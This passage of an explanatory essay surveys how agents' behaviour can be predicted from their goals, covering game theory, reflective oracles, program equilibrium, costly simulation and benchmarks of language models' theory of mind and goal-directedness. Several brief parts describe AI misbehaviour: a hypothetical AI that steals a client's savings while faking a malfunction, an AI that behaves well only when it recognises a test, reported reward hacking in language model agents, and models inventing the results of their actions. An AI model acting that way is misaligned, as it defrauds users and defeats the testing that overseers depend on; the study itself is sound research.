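The denominator sums over all available actions. β, called the inverse temperature, multiplies every utility, so lowering it from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as dividing the utilities by ten. An agent that values machine A at 10 and machine B at 6 then uses A with probability 0.60 instead of 0.98. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect maximiser.

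A program can estimate β from past choices. If the agent has faced this choice 100 times and used A 60 times, the best estimate is ln(60/40) / 4, or about 0.1. The program can then predict new choices. For example, if one machine were worth 30 and another 10, an agent with β = 0.1 would pick the better one about 88% of the time.

The softmax rule assumes that mistakes become rarer as they lose the agent more utility, but some mistakes don't follow this pattern. The agent whose faulty program reads 0.2 as 0.8 will use machine B every time, but softmax gives A a probability of at least one half, whatever the value of β. To predict this agent, the inference program must contain a model of the fault.

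Programs can model some limits on planning simply. An agent that looks only one day ahead will run a worn machine that it should service, and the observer can predict this by stopping value iteration after the first sweep. If the agent doesn't know about one of the machines, the observer can delete that machine from the list of actions.

### An agent that models others on itself

An agent that has learned to pursue many goals already contains a rough model of how other agents would pursue them. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues built on this idea in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their agent uses a neural network that takes in the state of a game, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To model the other player, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with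 the two goals swapped.

If the agent knew the other player's goal, it could use it to predict the player's next move. In these experiments the goal was hidden, so the agent also had to infer it from the player's moves. After each move, the agent adjusted its guess, usually ten times, so that the move it had just seen became more likely under that guess.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three small games on a grid. In the recipe game, two players competed for ingredients, with only enough for one to finish. The agent using the method won about 75–80% of games against players that did not explicitly infer its goal, and lost about 15–20%. But it lost by a large margin to an otherwise similar agent that knew its opponent's true goal.

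In the coin game, the players shared a reward for collecting coins of either player's colour, and lost some of it for collecting coins of a third colour. Two of the rival methods correctly predicted the other player's next action about half the time, but their agents collected as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's. An agent can therefore be fairly good at predicting another's moves without learning the goal behind them. The agent that modeled others on itself collected significantly more coins of its partner's colour than of the third colour.

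Across the three games, this agent correctly identified the other player's goal in about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, its correct identifications usually came within the first five moves.

The test was easy in some respects. There were only three to five possible goals, both players could see the whole grid, and the other player often came from the same training. Because the other player had similar beliefs and abilities, the agent could usefully predict its behavior by working out what it would do itself with the same goal. Raileanu and colleagues left players that differ from the agent for future work. Language models can take a goal as an ordinary sentence, so researchers have since been able to try a much wider range of goals.

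### When such a program works

A program can infer an agent's actions from its utility function if it meets several conditions, some of which differ between advice and prediction.

- It can compute the goal on its own world model. A count of paperclips is suitable if the model contains paperclips. "A happy family" is not suitable until someone specifies which states of the model count as happy.
- It has the right beliefs, which are accurate ones for advice and the agent's own for prediction.
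- Its search is adequate. An adviser should find the best plan it can. A predictor should find the plan that the agent would find, and a cleverer search may mislead it.
- It has enough computing power to finish before the agent acts. A perfect forecast of tomorrow's choice is no use if it takes a year to produce.
- The agent does not react to the prediction. Keeping the forecast secret stops the agent from defying it, unless the agent can work it out for itself, a case for which mathematicians have devised reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

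## What happens when the predicted agent also predicts?

Suppose a factory's control program reads a forecast of which of two machines it will use, and then uses the other one. An observer can't show this program a correct forecast, even if the observer has a copy of its code.

The same problem arises if the program can make the forecast itself. Suppose a predictor can work out any agent's choice from the agent's code. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, describe an agent that runs such a predictor on its own code and does the opposite. The predictor must either be wrong about this agent or run forever, so, again, no program can predict every agent. Nayakar and Srikanth go on to argue that no machine could simulate free will, but the agent in their argument is an ordinary computer program.

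An ordinary goal, such as getting the highest payoff, can give an agent reason to act against a prediction of its own choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an offer with two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and otherwise pays nothing. A deterministic agent that knows everything that follows from its own code would know its own choice. If that choice is the safe option, the risky one would pay more, and if it is the risky option, the safe one would pay more. The agent therefore can't both know what it will choose and choose what it knows to be best.

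An agent can often avoid this trap by deciding without first predicting itself. The post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a program that has its own code and its world's code. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if I use A, there will be 10 paperclips" and "if I use B, there will be 30". After a while it stops searching and takes the action for which it has proved the highest number of paperclips.

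Suppose this program could prove early in its search that it will not use A. In logic, anything follows from a false premise, so it could also prove that using A would make a billion paperclips. It would then use A, and would have proved something false. So if its mathematics is consistent, the program can't prove what it will do before it acts. An observer can find out by running a copy. But the post warns that the method fails badly when one agent uses it to reason about another.

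### Predicting only the probabilities

A forecast can also be a probability. Suppose the contrary program reads a forecast p of the probability that it will use machine A, and then uses A with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 1/2 stays correct after the program reads it. Such a value is called a fixed point, because the output equals the input.

A more abrupt program may have no fixed point. If it always uses A when p is 1/2 or less and always uses B when p is more, the true probability of A is 1 for forecasts up to 1/2 and 0 for higher ones, so no forecast is correct. But if the program tosses a coin when p is exactly 1/2, a forecast of 1/2 is correct.

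In matching pennies, two players lead each other to choose randomly in this way. Ann and Ben each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. If the coins match, Ben pays Ann a dollar; otherwise Ann pays Ben a dollar. Each knows that the other wants money. If Ben were sure that Ann would play heads, he would play tails, but then Ann would do better to play tails too, and so on.

Suppose Ann plays heads with probability h. Ben's expected winnings are:

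Heads: (1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h

Tails: h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1

Ben should play tails if h is more than 1/2 and heads if it is less, and he is indifferent if it is exactly 1/2. The same reasoning applies to Ann, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own policy. Each player can then predict the other's probabilities but not which side the other will play.

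Suppose a sponsor gives Ann an extra two dollars whenever both coins are heads. Ann must still play heads half the time, even though heads now pays her more, because Ben's payoffs have not changed and she has to keep him indifferent. Ben's behaviour changes instead. If he plays heads with probability q, heads is worth 3q − (1 − q) to Ann and tails is worth (1 − q) − q. These are equal when q = 1/3. In this equilibrium Ann's utility function determines Ben's behaviour and his determines hers, so an observer who knows only Ann's utility function can't predict her probabilities.

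### When the players don't know each other's goals

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) replaces the dollars with snacks. If both players choose heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, he buys her a milk shake. If Ann chooses heads and Ben tails, she buys him a coke, and if she chooses tails and he chooses heads, she buys him a bag of chips. They play once a day. Each player knows their own tastes but can learn about the other's only by watching the other play.

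Suppose Ben has seemed to alternate between heads and tails for ten days, and Ann expects tails on the eleventh. She will play tails. If Ben is good at predicting Ann, he will expect this and play heads, so her prediction was wrong. Both players can be right only if at least one of them plays at random. But a perfectly rational player does this only when heads and tails are exactly equally good. If Ben thinks Ann will play heads with probability 0.127, he is indifferent only if:

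0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake)

Ben's tastes could be any numbers within some range, so the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. Ben could have made only a finite number of predictions by the eleventh day, one for each way the first ten days might have gone. The chance that his tastes satisfy any of the corresponding equations is therefore also zero, so on any given day at least one player is predicting badly.

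That argument, similar to one the economist James Jordan had made in 1993, assumes that the players care only about the current day. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. They start with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. They add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins, and let each player see only their own payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever the players believed at the start and however they learn from what they see. A player counts as having learned if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero, even if they make occasional bad forecasts.

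To see why, suppose both players predicted well for a long stretch. Each could average about zero by tossing a fair coin every day, and their payoffs add up to about zero, so neither can expect to get much more. If Ann strongly favoured one side of the coin, Ben would foresee it and win more than that. Both players must therefore keep randomising, which would require their payoffs to make them exactly indifferent between heads and tails.

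*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, as published, claims that the players' predictions of each other differ substantially from the actual probabilities "a positive fraction of the time", though not necessarily every day.

The theorem does not apply if the players know each other's utility functions, as they do when they play for dollars. It also concerns only the players' predictions, and an outside observer may do better. Suppose that in a game like matching pennies, each player assumes the other will play heads as often as before, and chooses the best reply. Foster and Young note that the overall share of heads then approaches its equilibrium value, so an observer could predict the long-run average even if neither player can predict the other's next move.

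The proof also assumes the players are perfectly rational. An agent that follows the softmax rule will randomise between two options that are only nearly equal in value, so the argument from exact indifference doesn't apply to it.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described conditions under which rational players learn to predict each other. Their players repeat the same game forever and use the rules of probability to update their beliefs about each other's policies. If each player initially gives some probability, however small, to the other's actual policy, both will eventually predict well. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth".

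The condition is hard to meet. Suppose Ann and Ben each think the other is tossing a biased coin, and each tries to learn the bias. Ann's current estimate will almost always make one side slightly better for her, so she will play that side for certain, and Ben will do the same. Neither is tossing a coin, so each gave zero probability to what the other is actually doing. Foster and Young credit the economist John Nachbar with showing that, in games like this one, it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that allows for the policies players will follow if they hold those beliefs.

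The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains an agent's best response when the agent thinks the others might be following any policy in the class. Researchers had found small classes that work, such as one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose two paperclip factories each choose every day whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each makes 30 paperclips, and if both defect, each makes 10. If only one defects, it makes 50 and the other makes none. On any given day, each factory makes more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both make more if both cooperate than if both defect.

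One class of policies consists of those that cooperate until a particular day, or until the other factory defects, and then defect forever. If one factory thinks the other will probably stop cooperating on day 20, its best response may be to stop on day 19, which is another policy in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class no longer contains every best response if we add tit-for-tat, a policy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

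A class containing every possible policy would have no such gaps, but there are too many policies for an agent to give each one a positive probability. The class of all computable policies is usually too small, because an agent that treats every program as a possible opponent must be more powerful than any of them. AIXI has this problem because it considers only computable environments, and a world containing another AIXI is not computable.

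### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. Any program may query the oracle about a program T, an input x and a probability p. The oracle must answer yes if T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. T can toss coins and consult the oracle, even about itself.

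Suppose the contrary control program asks the oracle whether the program will use machine A with probability greater than 1/2. The program uses B if the oracle answers yes and A if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program uses A with probability 1 − q.

- If q is less than 1/2, the program uses A more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1.
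- If q is more than 1/2, the program uses A less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the program uses A exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, and answering yes half the time is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this query exactly half the time, which doesn't help anyone predict which machine the program will use. Leike and colleagues prove that this randomness prevents anyone from using a reflective oracle to determine which programs halt, so its existence does not conflict with Turing's result or Rice's theorem.

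The oracle must also handle programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes when p is below 0.3 and no when p is above 0.5. Between these values, Leike and colleagues allow any answer. A later paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter definition. There must be a single threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, and the oracle must always answer yes below it and no above it, randomising only at the threshold itself. This is equivalent to dividing the remaining 0.2 of probability between the two outputs.

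The argument that a reflective oracle exists starts with a table that gives the probability of a yes for every possible query. If every program uses the table, its entries determine how likely each program is to output 1. Those likelihoods determine whether the correct answer to each query is yes or no, or whether any probability of yes is correct because the query is exactly at the threshold. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this process, meaning a table whose entries are all correct when programs use it.

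For the contrary program, we can graph the correct probability of a yes against q. The line starts at height 1, drops straight down to 0 at q = 1/2, and stays there. A consistent answer is a point where this line meets the diagonal, on which the two quantities are equal. They meet halfway down the drop. If the oracle were not allowed to answer at random, the drop would be a gap, and the diagonal would pass through it without touching the line. Fixed-point theorems extend this reasoning to infinitely many queries at once.

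The 2015 proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues give a procedure that takes the first k queries, tries answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, runs each program for at most k steps, and looks for contradictions. It then adds another query and makes the probabilities more precise. If it gets stuck, it goes back and changes earlier choices. Every answer eventually settles, so at least one reflective oracle has an anytime program, which AIXI as originally defined does not.

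### From the oracle to an equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose V(A) and V(B) are the values of using machines A and B, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what the other agents will do. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with this probability:

(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2

The program's probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when A is the better machine. The agent asks the oracle whether this is the case, then uses A if the answer is yes and B if it is no. If the machines are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does the agent no harm.

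When Ann and Ben play matching pennies like this for a dollar, the right answer to Ann's query depends on Ben's choice, which depends on the answer to his query, which depends on Ann's choice. The oracle's answers must be consistent with both choices. If they led Ann to favour heads, Ben would always play tails, and Ann would then have to play tails instead of favouring heads. The only consistent answers lead both players to choose heads half the time. In general, agents that choose their actions like this best respond to one another, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove that such policies exist in any computable multi-agent environment.

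Many games have more than one equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and their utility functions don't determine which side they will choose. If both consult the same reflective oracle, its answers will determine the side, but a different oracle might lead them to choose the other one. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. Real drivers rely on laws and customs, so an observer would have to know these as well as the drivers' goals.

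Leike and colleagues use the oracle to define a large class of policies that contains a grain of truth. The class includes every policy that an ordinary program can compute, as well as the best responses of agents who are uncertain which policy in the class the others are following. Such an agent can therefore consider the possibility that the others reason the same way it does.

However, a grain of truth is not enough for agents that must also learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, and Ben always plays heads, so Ann wins two-thirds of the time. Either player could win every time by noticing the other's pattern. But both have dogmatic priors like the one that kept AIXI using machine A, and they win often enough that changing policy never seems worth the risk.

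Agents can escape this by using Thompson sampling. Each agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, favoring more plausible ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agents explore. Leike and colleagues prove that each agent's policy is then within any chosen margin of its best response with probability approaching 1. The agents may still be wrong about what would happen in situations they never reach.

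Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it focused on agents that do not know the game. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players with beliefs over this class also approach an equilibrium when they play a known game repeatedly. They find this surprising for games like matching pennies, where players have to randomise, because Bayesian reasoning never requires this. They also extend the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs and construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

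This does not contradict Foster and Young, because the Bayesian players know the game, including each other's payoffs, and Foster and Young's players do not. Agents that use Thompson sampling don't need to know the payoffs, but they act on a hypothesis picked at random, so they are not perfectly rational in Foster and Young's sense.

These results show that agents can predict each other without contradiction, but they give little practical help in predicting two real agents. Programs can approximate the oracle to any desired accuracy, but this may take an unknown and perhaps enormous amount of time.

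### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld and colleagues take an approach that doesn't use an oracle. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose one option pays 0.6 and another pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under the standard theories, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. It seems more sensible to treat the digit as a coin toss and take the 0.6.

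Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions and has a set of hypotheses about how to make them. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. They call the agent a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what was promised.

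One can build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. A hypothesis can bid no more than the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that bid more than they earn run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that it can bid again from time to time.

In the offer that traps an all-knowing agent, a hypothesis that promises 1 from the risky option pays 1 and gets nothing back. A hypothesis that promises 1/2 from the safe option pays 1/2 and gets 1/2 back, so it never loses money. The agent therefore takes the safe option almost every time. It never has to work out what the other option would have given it, the question that caused the contradiction.

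Two of these agents can play against each other. In the paperclip factories' game, a factory can always make at least 10 paperclips by defecting, so each must average at least 10 in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for almost any pattern of play that gives both factories more than 10, some pair of these agents will settle into something very close to it. They might both cooperate and make 30 each, or take turns defecting and average 25. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as a strength of the theory, since some standard learning methods always end in defection. But it makes prediction harder, because an observer who knows that both factories want paperclips and are rational in this sense can predict a minimum for each but not whether they will cooperate.

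The guarantees also apply only in the limit. The agent could make any number of bad choices first, so an observer can't use the guarantees to predict its tenth or thousandth decision.

### Agents that run each other's code

If the factories are run by computer programs, each program might be able to read and run the other's code. Game theorists study a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play for them. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

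A natural program to submit would run the other player's program and do whatever it does. But if both players submit this program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With some small probability, say 5%, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two copies meet, they start a chain of simulations, each with a 5% chance of being the last. The chain has an average length of 20, and the chance that it is longer than 100 is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that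 simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both factories always cooperate.

Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program would cooperate 5% of the time and otherwise defect. The defector would therefore make (0.05 × 50) + (0.95 × 10) = 12 paperclips on average, compared with 30 for cooperating.

### Paying to simulate

This solution requires each program to have access to the other's code, and assumes that running that code doesn't lower either one's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the case where only one player can simulate the other, and doing so lowers its payoff.

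In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble has told the AI to cooperate, it will make $50,000 in profit for Alice and Bobble to split. If Bobble has told it to defect, it will take all $150,000 for Bobble and pretend to have malfunctioned. Without simulation, Bobble will probably defect if Alice trusts it, so she declines and neither side gains.

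Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to test what it will do, at a cost of $7,000. She will trust the AI only if it cooperates in the test. The table lists Alice's gain, then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars.

| Alice's choice | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without testing | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

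If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. But then Alice could save $7,000 by not simulating, and Bobble could take advantage of this by defecting. As in matching pennies, each side has to randomise to keep the other indifferent. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Trusting is worth 25 − 125d to Alice, and simulating is worth 18 − 25d. These are equal when:

25 − 125d = 18 − 25d, so d = 0.07

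Let s be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose she otherwise trusts Bobble without testing. Cooperating is worth 25 to Bobble whatever she does. Defecting is worth 150 if she doesn't simulate and nothing if she does. These are equal when:

150(1 − s) = 25, so s = 5/6

In this equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates 5/6 of the time. Alice gains an average of $16,250 (25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, in thousands of dollars), and Bobble gains $25,000. Both do better than if Alice had walked out.

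In this equilibrium, Alice simulates 5/6 of the time at any cost between zero and $20,000, because the cost doesn't appear in Bobble's calculation. Bobble, however, defects more often as the cost rises, from 2% of the time if simulation costs $2,000 to 15% if it costs $15,000. Above $20,000, simulation is too expensive to be useful, and Alice walks out.

Simulation makes trust possible here but does not guarantee it, because the game still has equilibria in which Alice walks out. If she expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, a $7,000 simulation isn't worth the money, and if she is going to walk out anyway, Bobble has no reason to cooperate. To predict the outcome, an observer who knows the utility functions and the cost of simulation would also need to know which equilibrium they are in.

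### When simulation does harm

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a wide class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In other games, simulation may help only one player, and if one player's gain is the other's loss, as in matching pennies, it can help only the simulator. In the paper's model, a simulation reveals the exact action the other player will take, including the result of any coin toss, so if Ann simulated Ben in matching pennies, she could match his coin every time.

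Being able to simulate another player can even hurt the simulator. In one of their games, the first player chooses up or down and the second chooses left or right, with these payoffs for the first and second player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the second player whatever the first does. Without simulation, the first player therefore expects left and chooses down, so the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If the first player will instead simulate the second and give the best response, the second does better to choose right, because the first will respond with up. The first then gets 1 and the second gets 2. Simulation lets the second player's choice influence the first's, which leaves the first player worse off even if simulating is voluntary and uses no resources.

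Simulation can harm both players when cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business together that would be worth 100 to each of them. The second would keep the profits in an account with a random four-letter password. If the first guessed the password and stole the money, the first would end up with 200 and the second with −10. If the guess was wrong, the first would go to jail, with a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, the first player won't guess, and the business goes ahead.

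Now suppose the first player can simulate the second choosing a password. If this costs less than 100, stealing is worth more than being honest. The second player foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the 100 they would have made. The first player would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use. In other games, both players do best when simulation is neither free nor too expensive, because one side would take advantage of the other at either extreme.

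All these results assume that the simulation is accurate and that the simulated agent can't tell it from the real situation. Bobble might give Alice false code or change the code after she has tested it. Even with the right code, an AI that could recognise a test might cooperate whenever Alice simulated it, then take the $150,000 once she trusted it with her savings.

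## How well do present AI systems predict or imitate an agent with a stated goal?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can ask a model what an agent with some goal would do, or tell the model to act as that agent. They can also treat the model itself as the agent, and try to predict its behavior from its preferences or from an objective it hides.

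A correct answer doesn't always show that a model inferred the agent's action from its goal. The training data contains so many stories about people pursuing goals that the model may only be reproducing a similar one.

### Predicting other people

Psychologists test young children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. To predict where Sally will look, a child has to consider where Sally believes the marble is, not where it actually is. Many language models can pass tests like this, but *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that small changes to the stories or instructions could make earlier models fail, which suggests that those models relied partly on familiar text.

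*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests theory of mind (ToM), the ability to work out what others believe and want, on a wider range of stories. Language models wrote 3,600 two-sentence stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. In one story, the potato chips in a can have gone mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested is asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable.

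The question of what Mary will do requires a prediction. Her goal is obvious, though the story doesn't state it, and her belief follows from nobody being able to see into the can. The table shows how often some of the 21 models gave the right answer. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Does the person know? | What will the person do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
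| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-3.5, an older model, got only 7.6% of the predictions right, far worse than guessing. It may have been answering the advice question, since someone who knows about the mould would advise Mary to report it. GPT-4o made this mistake explicitly when given a story about a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake inside. It predicted that her neighbour would keep away because of the snake, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about it.

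Reminding the models of their own answers about what the person knows raised the share of correct predictions from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o. Telling the models to think step by step helped these two less and did not help Llama-3.1-405B. The models could often use the person's belief to make a prediction, but they didn't reliably do so without a reminder.

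The high scores in the first column may overstate the models' ability to tell what a person knows. Every story is about someone who doesn't know the important fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on this question but 22.1% on predicting what the person would do.

Familiarity may also have affected the results, since several models judged behaviour better in stories about misleading containers, which resemble a classic psychology experiment with a Smarties tube. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old, so current models may do better. But *DialToM* (2026) reports the same gap on another test, RecToM, where models were also better at working out mental states than at predicting behaviour.

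Longer stories add another difficulty. Yi and colleagues used tests that include long sequences of household actions, followed by questions about what a person believes or wants. They had a language model translate each story into a formal planning language, and an ordinary program then kept track of where everything was and what each person had seen. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one test rose from 69.4% to 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for humans. Its accuracy on questions about beliefs hardly changed, but its accuracy on questions about goals rose from 51.5% to 89.0%.

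Most of these questions require inferring a goal from someone's actions, which is the reverse of prediction, but a predictor also has to keep track of what each person has seen. GPT-4o scored 88.3% on the same test using the researchers' own rules for the household world, and 74.9% when it had to write the rules itself. Losing track of events can't explain much of the failure on SimpleToM, whose stories are only two sentences long.

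A model that predicts another agent correctly may still fail to use the prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats adapting to what others will do as a separate ability from predicting it. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), 16 models that process both images and text had to coordinate using nonverbal signals, with 200 trials per model. Most failed to produce signals that pointed consistently in one direction, and their partners failed to act on the signals they received. Telling a model how many levels deep to reason about its partner's thoughts made no reliable difference.

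To give someone advice, a program may also need to put numbers on that person's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on choices between flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that the traveller would swap the first for the second in return for $50. The models' answers to such questions had large and persistent inconsistencies, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. A program that builds a utility function from these answers could therefore give different advice depending on which questions it used.

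### Acting on an assigned goal

A model that has to pursue a goal must answer the advice question for itself and then act on the answer.

Early tests were more like economics exams. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 models on a long list of skills that economists associate with rational choice. *STEER-ME* (2025), a follow-up on microeconomics, found that models often failed to recognise what a question required when its setting was realistic. A model that has learned textbook methods may do well on such exams without being able to plan.

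*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks with simulated toy blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%, so a careful agent would measure every block several times.

A model might build a short tower because it is bad at estimating heights or because it doesn't try hard enough. To separate these explanations, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill on its own, then calculated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully. They define goal-directedness as:

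GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 cm. Given how well it measures blocks, a model should be able to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is the gain it achieved divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

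"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, meaning they did not make full use of their skills to pursue the goal they were given, even though no main task had more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

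An observer who predicted a model's behavior from its instructions and tested skills would expect taller towers than the model built. The observer could correct for this, because the models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks. However, the experiments covered only one simulated world and left out models that reason at length before answering, because those kept making up the results of their own actions. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, so a model that skipped measurements might have been pursuing those goals instead.

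*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave models a description of an agent's attitude to risk and had them bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $10 to you. If you bid $7 and your strongest rival bids $8, you miss the chance to buy it for $8. If you bid $12 and your rival bids $11, you pay $11 for something worth $10. Bidding $10 never does worse than any other bid, whatever your attitude to risk.

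Some models were told that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $10 or nothing, which makes them averse to risk. These models bid too low more often. Claude, when told that it would pay $6 for the same coin toss, bid far above what the item was worth to it. The models seem to have imitated how a cautious or reckless person might bid, without working out whether caution would help in this auction.

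Training a model to act on a goal may work better than describing the goal to it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word) chooses by the softmax rule. The researchers trained an open-weight model to have one level of risk aversion, then did the same for a different level. They could recover both levels accurately from the model's choices on menus it had never seen in training.

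The trained model was therefore not just repeating memorised choices. But the new menus tested the same attitude the training had taught, and a cautious agent should choose cautiously from them. A model that had learned only a general habit of caution might pass this test and still bid too low in the auctions.

Training a model on a reward can also make it worse at what its designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds for language models. Each world has a reward that the agent can see and a hidden one that measures what the designers intended. Training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering safer ones. Predictions of these models' behavior based on their designers' intentions would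 therefore become less accurate as training went on.

The details of a reward can also change how a model plans. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compared trained models with several algorithms, including one that plans for the best final outcome and one that looks only one step ahead. The algorithm that best matched a model depended on whether the model's training had rewarded the final outcome or immediate progress.

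### Predicting a model from its preferences

A model may also have preferences that nobody assigned to it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model to choose between two of them at a time. They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices.

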